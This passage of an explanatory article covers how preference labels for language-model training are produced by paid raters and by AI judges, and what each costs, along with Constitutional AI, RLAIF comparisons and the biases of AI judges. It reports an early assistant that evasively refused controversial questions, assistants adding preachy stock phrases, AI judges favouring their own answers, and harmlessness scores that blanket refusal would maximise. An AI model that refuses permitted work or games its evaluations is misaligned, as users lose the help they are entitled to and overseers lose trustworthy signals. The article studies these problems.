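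The usual quality statistics can improve when raters cheat by using a chatbot. Suppose two people agree on 72% of pairs, as OpenAI's raters did on summaries. Then half of all votes start coming from one chatbot, which gives every rater the same answer on a pair and agrees with people 72% of the time. On a quarter of pairs, both votes come from the chatbot and always match. Agreement rises to 79% (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 72%), and a buyer might conclude that the raters have become more careful.

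That buyer would be paying the price of a human label for an AI one, and couldn't correct for the chatbot's known weaknesses. For example, swapping the order of the answers often reverses an AI judge's verdict, as it did in Jha's tests. A developer who knows it is using an AI judge can ask for a verdict in both orders, but a rater in a hurry will probably ask only once.

### Does time pressure add noise or bias?

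If rushing raters only adds random mistakes, it might still be worthwhile for a developer. Halving the time per vote would let the developer buy two votes, on different pairs, for the price of one. If unhurried raters err 17% of the time, as estimated earlier for OpenAI's, two rushed votes would provide more information than one unhurried vote as long as the rushed error rate stayed below about 26%. This again assumes that extra pairs cost almost nothing, and also that raters' mistakes are independent, which is probably untrue when they skim.

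Raters can see at a glance that an answer is long, confident and neatly formatted, but finding out that one of its sources doesn't exist takes time. If a false claim takes five minutes to find, raters who have only three minutes will all tend to prefer the more polished answer. Extra votes from raters under the same time limit won't correct the label, just as they wouldn't for the broken links that Anthropic's crowd workers overlooked.

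A developer can test how a time limit affects labels by having raters judge a few hundred of the same pairs without one. If the rushed raters chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the unhurried ones 52%, the limit has added a bias towards length. If many labels change but equally often in both directions, the limit has mainly added noise, and more votes will help.

### Does low pay itself lower quality?

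In a statement from the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes Google's employees and contractors, one rater wrote that most raters are as accurate as they can be in the little time they have, but that this leaves "dangerous gaps". *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a larger report by the union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers, interviewed 15, and concluded that poor conditions are widespread (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

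A union has an interest in this conclusion, and unhappy workers may be more likely to answer a survey or talk to a journalist. The leaked deadlines and guidelines are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. Together, these sources show that many raters have worked under severe time limits, but nobody compared their labels with more careful ones, so it's unclear how many were wrong as a result.

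The effect of pay is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes made at the same time. When the Meta project restarted at $16 an hour, workers found that Mercor had deleted the help and support channels and stopped them from messaging each other directly, and that there were no team leaders. If the tags got worse, the pay cut may have demoralized raters, or they may have had nobody to ask about unclear cases. On another Mercor project, pay fell by $8 an hour while the task became harder and the time allowed stayed the same.

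The level of pay may also affect labels differently from its structure. When raters are paid per comparison, a higher rate alone doesn't remove the reward for rushing. If the pay in the first table doubles to $40 an hour, the skimmer still earns twice as much as the careful rater, and the gap between them grows from $10 to $20 an hour.

Higher pay can also help by attracting people who have better options elsewhere and by making the job more worth keeping. Raters will then take more care if the vendor dismisses people for bad labels, but they will hurry more if it dismisses people for being slow. A well-paid expert with a strict target could therefore produce worse labels than a crowd worker who has time to look things up.

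Low pay doesn't always go with chaotic management. Bianet reports that Yandex, the Russian technology company, pays its experts much less than Mercor but has a reputation for stability and strong human team leaders. One consultant spent two years on the same project there and trusted his team leaders, until an email ended the project without notice. His account contains no evidence about label quality, but it suggests that researchers need to measure pay, time limits and supervision separately.

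We have no controlled study of how pay or time limits affect preference data. To run one, researchers could randomly assign raters to $15 or $30 an hour, and to a three-minute limit or none, and have all four groups judge the same 200 pairs. They would plant errors in some of the answers. If each group gave five votes per pair, and each vote took three minutes with the limit and five without, the raters' pay would total about $6,000. Researchers could then see whether higher pay helps when time is short, and whether extra time helps when pay is low.

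Vendors already have data that could partly show how pay affects labels. GlobalLogic's raters who came through staffing agencies earned about two thirds as much as their coworkers, according to The Nation. If both groups judged some of the same prompts under the same time limits, Google or GlobalLogic could compare the two groups' accuracy. The agencies may recruit different people, so the comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment, but it would need no new labels.

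### What quality controls catch and miss

Developers and vendors try to screen out bad labels with tests, audits and statistics. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a paper on how people who commission data work choose their workers, criticizes those people for mentioning workers mainly as "bad actors" who corrupt the data. The objection is partly about respect and partly practical, since replacing the raters won't improve the labels if the deadline is too short for anyone to check an answer.

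Qualification tests measure people's skills before a project starts. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but even a strict entrance test doesn't measure how someone will work after the client halves the time per task. The retail expert had the skill to do the work herself, but she turned to chatbots when her time target became too short.

Vendors can also mix in items for which they already know the right answer. If raters must get eight out of ten correct, someone who clicks at random has a 5% chance of passing. But if the test items are as hard as ordinary ones, almost a quarter of raters with the 17% error rate from the OpenAI example would fail. Easier items would avoid this, but people who skim and chatbots would pass too. On questions of taste, the "right" answer is just the developer's opinion, so raters can fail because they honestly disagree.

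Attention checks can also miss raters who overlook factual errors. Hosking and colleagues' raters nearly always marked down an answer to the wrong prompt, so they would have passed such a check, but they missed most of the factual errors. A rater can recognize a mismatched answer in seconds but may need minutes to check a claim.

Monitoring software measures activity rather than thought. At Mercor, the program pinged the television producer if he didn't type for a few minutes, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as "unproductive". Comparing two long answers is mostly reading, so a careful rater may look idle. A rater who wants to cheat can open a chatbot on another device, or switch the program off as the retail expert did.

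In an audit, a second person reviews a sample of labels. Whether audits deter skimming depends on how many errors they catch and what happens to the rater afterwards. In the first table, raters earn $1 per comparison, so a skimmer who completes 20 an hour makes $10 an hour more than a careful rater who completes 10. Suppose the skimmer is wrong on 25% of items and the careful rater on 10%, and the vendor audits 5% of labels. If the auditor catches every error in the sample, that would be 0.25 errors per hour for the skimmer and 0.05 for the careful rater. Each caught error would then have to cost the rater $50 to cancel the gain from skimming.

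A vendor can penalize raters for errors by threatening to dismiss them. But a rater who prefers a short answer when the auditor prefers a long one faces the same threat, so raters may start to guess what the auditor wants. An auditor who has three minutes per item will also miss the same errors as the raters.

### Giving unreliable raters less weight

Instead of dismissing raters, a developer can keep all the labels and count some for less. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this while training the language model. Their method assumes that every pair has one true preference, and that each rater reports it correctly with a certain probability, called the rater's reliability. It first estimates how likely each label is to be correct:

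w = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Here r is the rater's reliability, and p is the probability that the rater chose the better answer, as estimated by the language model being trained. The method then trains the model on the rater's label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. It also moves r towards the average w of that rater's labels, and repeats both steps as training continues.

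Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks an answer that the model gives only a 20% chance of being better. Then w is 0.69, so most of the label's weight still goes to that answer. If the rater's reliability were 0.67, w would be 0.33, and two thirds of the weight would go to the rejected answer.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, which records who gave each label. They trained two small language models with ordinary DPO and with a RE-PO version of it that weights the labels. An AI judge compared the models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers. After a correction for length, weighting raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama 3 model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

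In their larger set of experiments, Cao and colleagues used data without any information about raters, so they treated all labels as coming from one person. Those results can't show whether the method identifies careless raters. The gains also depended on the settings. Weighting improved the Mistral model's win rate over ordinary DPO by 7 points with the settings they chose, and by 1.6 to 4.9 points with the alternatives they tried.

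In a simulation, Cao and colleagues added random errors to some raters' labels, and their method's estimates of each rater's reliability closely followed the true values. Random errors are the easiest kind to find, because a rater who makes them disagrees with everyone else. If most raters skim and prefer polished answers, the language model may learn that preference too, and the few who check facts will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could also lead the method to trust incorrect labels.

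RE-PO can also penalize people for having unusual tastes. Suppose the model assigns the more popular answer in every pair an 80% chance of being better. Under those probabilities, even a perfect rater would choose the less popular answer 20% of the time on average. If the model's probabilities stay fixed, the formula gives the following reliabilities.

| Rater | Chooses the less popular answer | Estimated reliability |
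|---|---|---|
| Typical taste | 20% of pairs | 1.00 |
| Somewhat unusual taste | 40% | 0.67 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0.50 |
| Strong minority taste | 60% | 0.33 |

In a dataset where most people like long answers, a person who consistently likes short ones could therefore get a lower score than someone who never reads the answers. When the person who likes short answers chooses the less popular answer, RE-PO gives 89% of the label's weight to the other one.

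The method does catch some real mistakes. Cao and colleagues found choices that were off-task or didn't fit the prompt among the labels it estimated were very unlikely to be correct. On MultiPref, it also estimated low reliability for a noticeable minority of raters. A developer could show such raters some pairs twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, to find out whether they are careless or have unusual but stable tastes.

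## Why did developers turn to AI feedback?

Giving unreliable raters less weight limits the damage they do, but it can't supply missing fact-checks, and the developer still has to pay for every label and wait for it. An AI judge delivers a label in seconds, usually for a few cents. It also spares people from reading violent or hateful answers and can apply some knowledge of subjects for which experts are hard to hire. The team that made AI feedback well known also wanted to correct a fault that its own raters' labels had helped cause.

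### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic's early RLHF assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After a user said something objectionable, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Crowd workers had rewarded such replies, probably because Anthropic had asked them only about harm, and a reply like "I can't answer that" is harmless.

Many of the same researchers then trained a replacement without any human labels for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give four reasons for trying this. They wanted AI to help people supervise other AI systems, including ones that may eventually exceed human abilities. They wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead of dodging questions. They thought a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution, would be easier to inspect than tens of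 thousands of labels. They also wanted to be able to change the goal of training without collecting new human labels each time. They mention cost only indirectly, when they remark that AI supervision may be more efficient.

The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it often helped with harmful requests too. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the assistant recommends an app for it. The researchers tell the assistant to look for anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its own answer, and it writes that the hack would invade the neighbor's privacy. They then tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

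Bai and colleagues produced four such revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then took a language model trained only to predict text and fine-tuned it on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the second revision calls theft illegal, but the next critique is that the answer should mention this. A later critique is that the language is too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests a child. The answers still became less harmful, mostly at the first revision. With the largest models, skipping the critique barely changed the harmlessness scores.

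Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge compares them. The judge's input contains the conversation, both answers and one principle drawn at random from another set of 16. Under one of these principles, the judge picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The judge's label is a probability. If the judge gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, the researchers rescale these to 75% and 25%. Training on this label moves the reward model toward predicting 75% as well, which means a score gap of 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the label were simply "A", training would keep pushing the two scores further apart. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than plain choices.

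Large models chose the better answer more often on test questions when they first reasoned in writing. But after arguing for one answer, a model gave it a probability close to 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities used as training labels to between 40% and 60%, so the reward model was trained toward a score gap of at most about 0.4. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

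In the last step, Anthropic trained a reward model on the AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

### Which labels stayed human?

People labeled 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the AI judge labeled 182,831 for harmlessness, or 57% of the total. Crowd workers wrote all the helpfulness prompts and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335. The researchers wrote the principles and worked examples for the judge. The judge that reasoned in writing was an RLHF model, so it had learned from human labels for helpfulness.

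Crowd workers also judged whether the method had worked, making more than 18,000 comparisons between models. They found the new assistant less harmful than the older one and about as helpful. But Anthropic had changed their instructions, telling them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas the older assistant had learned from labels that favored evasion. The test therefore penalized the older assistant for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. RLHF might have produced an equally good assistant if people had relabeled the old comparisons under the new instructions.

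The experiment is better evidence that AI feedback makes the goal easy to change. Some of the new assistants sounded harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". *Claude’s Constitution* (2023), Anthropic's blog post about the principles behind its Claude models, describes how the company added principles against preachy and overreactive answers. Much longer and more specific principles tended to work worse, so finding good wording took trial and error. With human raters, each trial would have required new instructions, more calibration and another batch of labels.

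### How did the method spread?

Anthropic could use its own models as judges, but most teams had nothing comparable. According to Lambert, models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough to supervise a data pipeline, but GPT-4-class models were. Constitutional AI came before GPT-4, but its judge mainly had to decide which answer was less harmful, a narrower question than which is better overall. Even on that question, Bai and colleagues reported that the judge's accuracy only approached that of reward models trained on human labels.

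In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to build a preference dataset that anyone could train on. They argued that limits on money, time and raters' knowledge had kept existing human datasets either small or confined to a few tasks. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family so that a particular writing style wouldn't always be associated with good or bad answers.

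GPT-4 scored all four answers to a prompt together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of each score and had to give reasons. Cui and colleagues hoped that scoring the answers side by side would make GPT-4's standards more consistent. They also collected an overall score for each answer separately. A reward model trained on these overall scores was 3 points less accurate on one of four test sets and about equally accurate on the others.

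The scores yielded 340,025 pairs, more than twice as many as the largest human dataset in the paper's comparison. A developer can use the scores for DPO by pairing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the others at random. A small team could then train a chatbot on preferences without hiring raters or fitting a reward model. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent preference dataset of its kind and credits it with starting the wave of models trained with DPO.

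Cui and colleagues also checked reward models against human choices. A model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer that people preferred in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human datasets. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but those comparisons came from the same sources as three of the four test sets. Accuracy on the fourth, from WebGPT, only rose from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model may therefore have learned more about the habits of particular rater pools than about people in general.

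AI feedback has since become the usual choice for teams without a data budget. Lambert recommends that beginners try it first and expects them to add human data if their work grows. Some teams avoid labeling altogether by using a reward model someone else trained.

### What does an AI label cost?

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with a higher price for the tokens that the model writes than for those it reads:

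cost per verdict = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Suppose a developer pays $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If the instructions, prompt and two answers come to 2,500 tokens and the judge writes a 500-token explanation, one verdict costs $0.02. Since swapping the answers often changes the verdict, the developer should have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which costs $0.04. For 50,000 comparisons, the total is $2,000.

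The table varies the length of the text and the judge's reasoning. All the token counts and prices are assumptions for illustration.

| Task for the AI judge | Input and output tokens | One verdict | Both orders | 50,000 comparisons, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, verdict only | 1,000 and 10 | $0.004 | $0.008 | $420 |
| Longer answers, brief explanation | 2,500 and 500 | $0.02 | $0.04 | $2,000 |
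| The same, with a model at a tenth of the price | 2,500 and 500 | $0.002 | $0.004 | $200 |
| Longer answers, extended reasoning | 2,500 and 5,000 | $0.11 | $0.22 | $11,000 |
| Long documents, extended reasoning | 30,000 and 5,000 | $0.22 | $0.44 | $22,000 |

Lambert's often-quoted figure of less than a cent for a model such as GPT-4o fits short answers or a cheap judge. At $4 per million tokens, reading 2,500 tokens costs a cent before the judge produces any output. Extended reasoning adds even more to the cost, because providers usually charge for it as output. A developer who wants a careful verdict on a difficult question could easily pay 20 or 40 times Lambert's figure.

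Even so, the most expensive row is far below the human prices estimated earlier, which were about $470,000 for 50,000 crowd comparisons and $10.4 million for expert ones. Discarding inconsistent labels doesn't narrow the gap much. If the judge's preference changes on 24% of pairs when the order of the responses is reversed, and the developer drops those pairs, the price of a usable comparison rises from 4 cents to 5.3 cents.

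UltraFeedback is a more realistic example. Its average prompt and four answers total about 1,400 tokens. If GPT-4 scored one quality at a time, with 600 tokens of instructions and 400 of output, the whole dataset would cost about $4,100 to score at the prices above, or 1.2 cents per pair. Crowd workers would charge around $3.2 million for the same number of comparisons.

These sums exclude the cost of finding good prompts and checking the AI judge. If a developer checked the judge by having experts label 500 of the 50,000 pairs, with one expert per pair, it would cost about $35,000, more than 17 times the $2,000 for the AI labels. So even with AI feedback, most of the labeling budget can go to people. A team that can't afford this check may skip it, and then it won't know how reliable its AI labels are.

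Lambert points out that human labor costs stay roughly constant while the price of a given level of AI performance falls. The cost gap should therefore widen for any fixed task, although developers may spend some of the savings on longer reasoning. He thinks low prices mattered most for experiments, because they let people who could never have afforded human data try RLHF.

### Waiting for labels

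Buyers wait weeks for human labels. An AI judge that takes ten seconds per verdict and handles 100 requests at once could judge 50,000 pairs of answers in both orders in under three hours. The developer can have it compare answers from the latest version of its model, so the labels don't become outdated while a vendor recruits raters. Bai and colleagues expected AI feedback to let developers fully automate updating the labels as the model changes.

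Developers still need time to find out whether people like the updated model. Otherwise they know only that the AI judge rates it highly. Speed also makes mistakes harder to catch. When a vendor delivers labels weekly, someone can notice a badly worded instruction after the first batch, but an AI judge may have applied it to every pair within hours. Bai and colleagues warned that their method makes it easier to release systems that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed.

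### Inconsistent raters

A single AI judge can apply the same written rule to every pair of responses without getting tired or rushing to meet a time target. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback, that human data has high noise and low bias while AI data has low noise and high bias. Switching to AI feedback may therefore replace random errors, which a developer could have averaged out, with systematic errors that averaging doesn't remove.

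The rule understates both the bias in human labels and the inconsistency of AI judges. Human labels can be quite biased, as when Anthropic's crowd workers overlooked broken links. An AI judge may give the same verdict every time it sees identical input but still change that verdict when the answers swap places, as Jha's judges often did.

An AI judge also doesn't settle disagreements about taste. If half of all users prefer the shorter of two answers but the judge always picks the longer one, its labels hide a disagreement that would have shown up as split votes among human raters.

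### Scarce expertise

A general-purpose model can judge answers about both tax law and organic chemistry, so developers don't need to recruit anyone. Anthropic argued in a 2023 post that crowd workers will struggle to keep up with or fully understand models' answers as these become more complex. Cui and colleagues expect AI labels to improve along with the models that produce them, whereas advances in technology don't by themselves improve a pool of human raters.

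But an AI judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it judges. If neither has learned that two drugs interact dangerously, the judge won't mark down an answer that recommends both. Similarly, Bai and colleagues think AI could supervise very capable systems only if the supervisor's ability keeps pace and it continues to pursue the goals people intended. According to Lambert, AI data dominates where models are more reliable than people, while people remain essential for establishing correct answers and at the limits of what models can do. Experts are also scarcest at those limits, so AI feedback relieves the shortage mainly by freeing them from easier work.

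### Exposure to harmful text

People who label answers for harmlessness have to read harmful ones. Anthropic listed this first among the shortcomings of human feedback in a 2023 post, and said AI feedback avoids the need for many people to view large amounts of traumatic material. In the 2022 experiment, nobody had to compare the 182,831 pairs of answers to harmful prompts.

People did have to write many of the prompts. Crowd workers had written 42,496 of them by trying to bait a model into saying something harmful, which Bai and colleagues call "rather unsavory work". They hoped that AI would eventually take over this job as well. It hasn't fully done so, since Anthropic still lists adversarial testing and safety evaluation among its crowd workers' tasks in 2026. Some exposure to harmful text may be unavoidable as long as developers want a person to confirm that the judge recognizes harm.

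### What do developers disclose in 2026?

Anthropic documents its use of both human raters and AI-generated data, but not how much each contributes to its preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection". It also lists synthetic data from other models among the training data, and synthetic data can include both AI-written answers and AI judgments. Anthropic trained the models to follow the values in Claude's constitution, a new version of which was published in January. The card's description of training doesn't mention whether AI judges compared answers using the constitution's principles, as they did in 2022.

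Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, describes the crowd workers in almost identical words. The passage therefore looks like a standard statement about the company, and is only weak evidence of how Anthropic trained either model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), on the data behind Claude Opus 5, is more specific and confirms that reinforcement learning used preference data. It also mentions feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and data from employees' use of internal models. It doesn't identify who or what labeled the preferences.

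According to Lambert, NVIDIA trained several of its Nemotron models with both human preferences from Scale AI and AI feedback. The software company Cursor used AI feedback in another form for its coding model Composer 2.5. An AI judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Training then moved the model towards what it would have written with the hint.

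The leading laboratories' overall mix of human and AI feedback is unknown. Lambert observes, however, that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies often find that AI labels perform about as well. This may be because any competitor can buy labels from the same public model, but not another company's raters, instructions and years of calibration. Lambert suggests that the advantage may also come from realistic prompts and signals from users' behavior, rather than from the labels themselves.

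He adds that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a model in a real product. The laboratories best placed to find out have a commercial reason not to publish the answer.

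## How well do AI labels stand in for human ones?

The leading laboratories may keep buying human labels because people and AI judges make different kinds of errors. If Lambert's rule of thumb is right, human labels are noisier and AI labels more biased, so extra votes should improve human labels more than AI ones.

Suppose crowd workers and an AI judge both mislabel 28% of pairs. The crowd workers' errors are all random. The AI judge's fixed preference for long answers makes it mislabel the same 20% of pairs every time, and it errs at random on 10% of the rest. The table shows how often the majority label is wrong as the developer collects more votes per pair.

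| Votes per pair | Crowd workers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 19% | 22% |
| 5 | 14% | 21% |
| 11 | 6% | 20% |

AI votes are cheap, but those after the third add very little. Real crowd workers have their own biases, such as rewarding broken links, so the crowd-worker column is too optimistic.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried averaging several verdicts from a judge model in Google's PaLM 2 family. The model generated an explanation of which of two summaries was better, then a verdict. With a single explanation generated without randomness, the verdict matched the human label on 78.0% of pairs. When the researchers sampled 16 explanations with some randomness and averaged the verdicts, agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

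Random sampling may have made each explanation worse, so that comparison may understate the benefit of averaging. A cleaner test keeps the amount of randomness fixed and changes only the number of samples. In that test, the results with four and 16 samples were within 0.4 points of each other. Four samples had apparently removed most of the noise that averaging can remove. The remaining disagreement must have come from the judge's biases or noise in the human labels.

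### Training on AI labels and on human labels

Lee and colleagues ran the first well-known direct comparison between RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They took existing human preference datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's conversations, and had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. They then trained small PaLM 2 models on each set of labels, and human raters compared the models' outputs.

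The table shows how often raters preferred the first model named in each column. Figures in brackets are estimates of what the result would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| Task | AI labels against no RL | Human labels against no RL | AI labels against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) | 50% (47%) |
| Helpful conversation | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) | 52% (50%) |

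AI and human labels worked about equally well on these two tasks. With either kind of label, more than half of the apparent gain in summaries came from length.

For a third task, raters marked each answer to a sensitive prompt as harmless or harmful. The model trained on AI labels gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the model without reinforcement learning. But a model that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the answers were better.

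Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost 67 cents and an AI label 6 cents, including a second verdict with the answers swapped. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's price list for classifying text. That figure is far below the $9.40 estimated earlier for a usable crowd comparison, which includes the cost of three votes and discarded data.

The AI judge was much larger than the models it helped train, so its labels may have passed on some of a stronger model's knowledge. To test this for summaries, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with a judge as small as the model being trained. This judge matched human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, yet the trained model still beat the model it started from 68% of the time. After adjusting for length, it won 59% of the time, the same as with the large judge.

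This makes the tie between AI and human labels less impressive. If a judge only moderately better than a coin toss produced almost the same improvement, the summary task may not have distinguished good labels from mediocre ones. Another result suggests that it did. When the researchers changed only the large judge's instructions, its agreement with people rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, and the model trained on the better labels won 59% of direct comparisons (55% after adjusting for length).

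The reward models also differed more than the final models did. Those trained on human labels predicted other human choices better than those trained on AI labels, by 5 points for summaries and 8 for helpfulness. The test labels came from the same rater pools as the human training labels, which gave the human-trained models an advantage.

Newer comparisons are less favorable to AI labels, or harder to interpret. *TaP* trained ten versions of small Chinese-language models on about 17,000 human-labeled pairs, and ten on about 11,000 AI-labeled pairs. With DPO, the models trained on AI labels got higher scores from GPT-4o in all ten comparisons on the main test. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, they did so in only five. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, and because the grader was also an AI, the models trained on AI labels may have scored higher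 by learning to produce answers that AI judges score highly.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI report a larger advantage for human labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They collected preference pairs from public datasets and tried to identify the mislabeled ones. When AI judges and an existing reward model did this alone for eight rounds, the average score of the team's new reward models on standard tests rose from 71.0 to 74.2. When human labels guided the process, the score reached 79.0. Reversing the labels that looked wrong raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance, but made little difference without it.

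These tests measure a reward model's accuracy, while Lee and colleagues measured what people thought of a trained chatbot. The tests also include difficult mathematics and knowledge questions, where a mistaken label is more likely to matter than in a summary of a Reddit post. Using the most capable models of the time might have narrowed the gap, but Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run their AI-only process on them at scale.

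### Why do AI judges agree with one another?

The human agreement of nearly 80% reported in *TaP* comes from three PhD students who judged 300 pairs of answers. Six AI judges labeled the same pairs.

| Who was compared | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78% | 77–80% |
| A person and an AI judge | 83% | 74–90% |
| Two AI judges | 93% | 90–96% |

The paper describes agreement between AI judges as consistently above 90%, although two of the 15 combinations fall just below. This agreement shows that the judges are consistent, but not that they are correct, because six copies of one model would agree on every pair even if their labels were bad.

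We can use the other two rows to estimate how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes. If people err independently, 78% agreement implies that each person errs on about 12% of pairs. A judge that agrees with such people 83% of the time would err on about 6%. Two judges with independent error rates of 6% would agree on 88% of pairs, but the real judges agreed on 93%, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

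The estimate treats every pair as having one right answer and ignores ties, which the students could choose. It also puts the AI judges' error rate at half that of a single person, which may be specific to this test. The answers came from 65 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs must have contained one clearly better answer. But a developer training a strong model usually compares answers of similar quality.

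In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared AI judges with 33 graduate students on 720 answer pairs from Anthropic's data. The AI judges tended to agree with one another more than the students did. The AI judges' labels correlated only moderately with the students' choices, and they agreed poorly with the students on how much better one answer was than the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the models share biases and lack diversity.

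But the students weren't very consistent either. When each student scored the two answers separately and, at another time, compared them directly, the two methods gave the same result (A, B or no preference) only 60% of the time. So a moderate correlation with their labels doesn't show that an AI judge is bad. The correlation may also be moderate because the judge answered a slightly different question.

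Pairs in which one answer is demonstrably correct give a better test. JudgeBench is a set of such pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 59.8% of pairs overall and in 50.6% of the knowledge pairs, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.2% overall at its highest effort setting but only 67.5% on knowledge. Newer models should do better, but these uneven results show that a developer can't assume a judge is equally reliable in every subject.

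### The biases of AI judges

Jha's tests showed that an AI judge's verdict often depends on the order of the answers. Lee and colleagues found this bias especially common in smaller judge models.

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, a weak preference for A. Liu and colleagues instead put the answers in random order, which turns the bias into noise that more labels can reduce. Neither method affects biases that don't depend on order, such as a preference for longer answers.

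RM-Bench, a test, measures bias towards length and formatting by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and varying only the style. It is mainly used on reward models, which can learn such biases from their training labels. The table gives some of Liu and colleagues' results. In the last column, the incorrect answer has the more attractive style.

| Reward model | Correct when styles match | Correct when the wrong answer looks better |
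|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 80% | 54% |
| Skywork's earlier model (27 billion) | 72% | 42% |
| Skywork's new model (8 billion) | 95% | 87% |

The earlier Skywork model did worse than random guessing. The new one, trained on labels that people had helped correct, makes far fewer of these errors. But human labels don't fully solve the problem, because people prefer long answers too, as the length-adjusted results of Lee and colleagues show.

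AI judges also tend to prefer answers they wrote themselves, which researchers call self-preference. Those answers may be better, so the test is whether a judge picks them more often than people who compare the same pairs without knowing who wrote what. If the judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and people pick them 50% of the time, the 10-point difference is a sign of self-preference. *TaP*'s dataset could have this bias because GPT-4 wrote one of the five answers to each prompt and supplied all the final labels.

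A related problem, preference leakage, occurs when a judge favors models trained on its own outputs or those of a closely related model. *TaP* doesn't test for this, but its published scores allow a rough check. It fine-tuned five models separately on data generated with GPT-4 and with DeepSeek-V2. Two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then scored the results on the same Chinese benchmark. The table shows how far ahead the models trained on GPT-4 data were, on a ten-point scale.

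| Model trained | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.29 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.32 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.51 | −0.08 |
| Average | +0.26 | +0.01 |

In every row, GPT-4o rated the GPT-4 data more favorably than DeepSeek-V3 did. The same is true of all five models on the paper's second benchmark, although the average difference between the judges is about half as large. For the largest model, the two judges rate different datasets as better.

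This pattern is consistent with preference leakage but doesn't prove it. The judges could have different preferences for other reasons, and the paper is unclear about whether DeepSeek-V2 wrote the answers in its dataset or only the prompts. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge unrelated to the models being compared, or by combining judges from several companies. Combining judges helps less if they share biases, as their high agreement suggests they do.

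### Dividing labels between people and AI

Lambert describes research that sends difficult pairs to people and has AI label the rest. The developer then has to decide which pairs are difficult. One method is to have the AI judge label each pair several times and send people the pairs on which its labels differ.

Collecting human labels only for pairs with split votes works badly for the biased judge from the first example. Its three votes split on about 22% of pairs, or 10,800 out of 50,000, and crowd labels for these would cost about $102,000 at $9.40 each. The majority vote is wrong on only 10% of them, so each corrected label costs $94 even if people never err. Pairs chosen at random would cost only $42 per correction, because the judge is wrong on 22% of all pairs. Most of its errors come from its preference for long answers, and its votes never split on those pairs.

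If the judge's errors were all random, still at a rate of 28%, the result would reverse. Sending people the split votes would cost $34 per correction, compared with $49 for choosing pairs at random. A developer should therefore have people label a random sample first to find out what kind of errors the judge makes.

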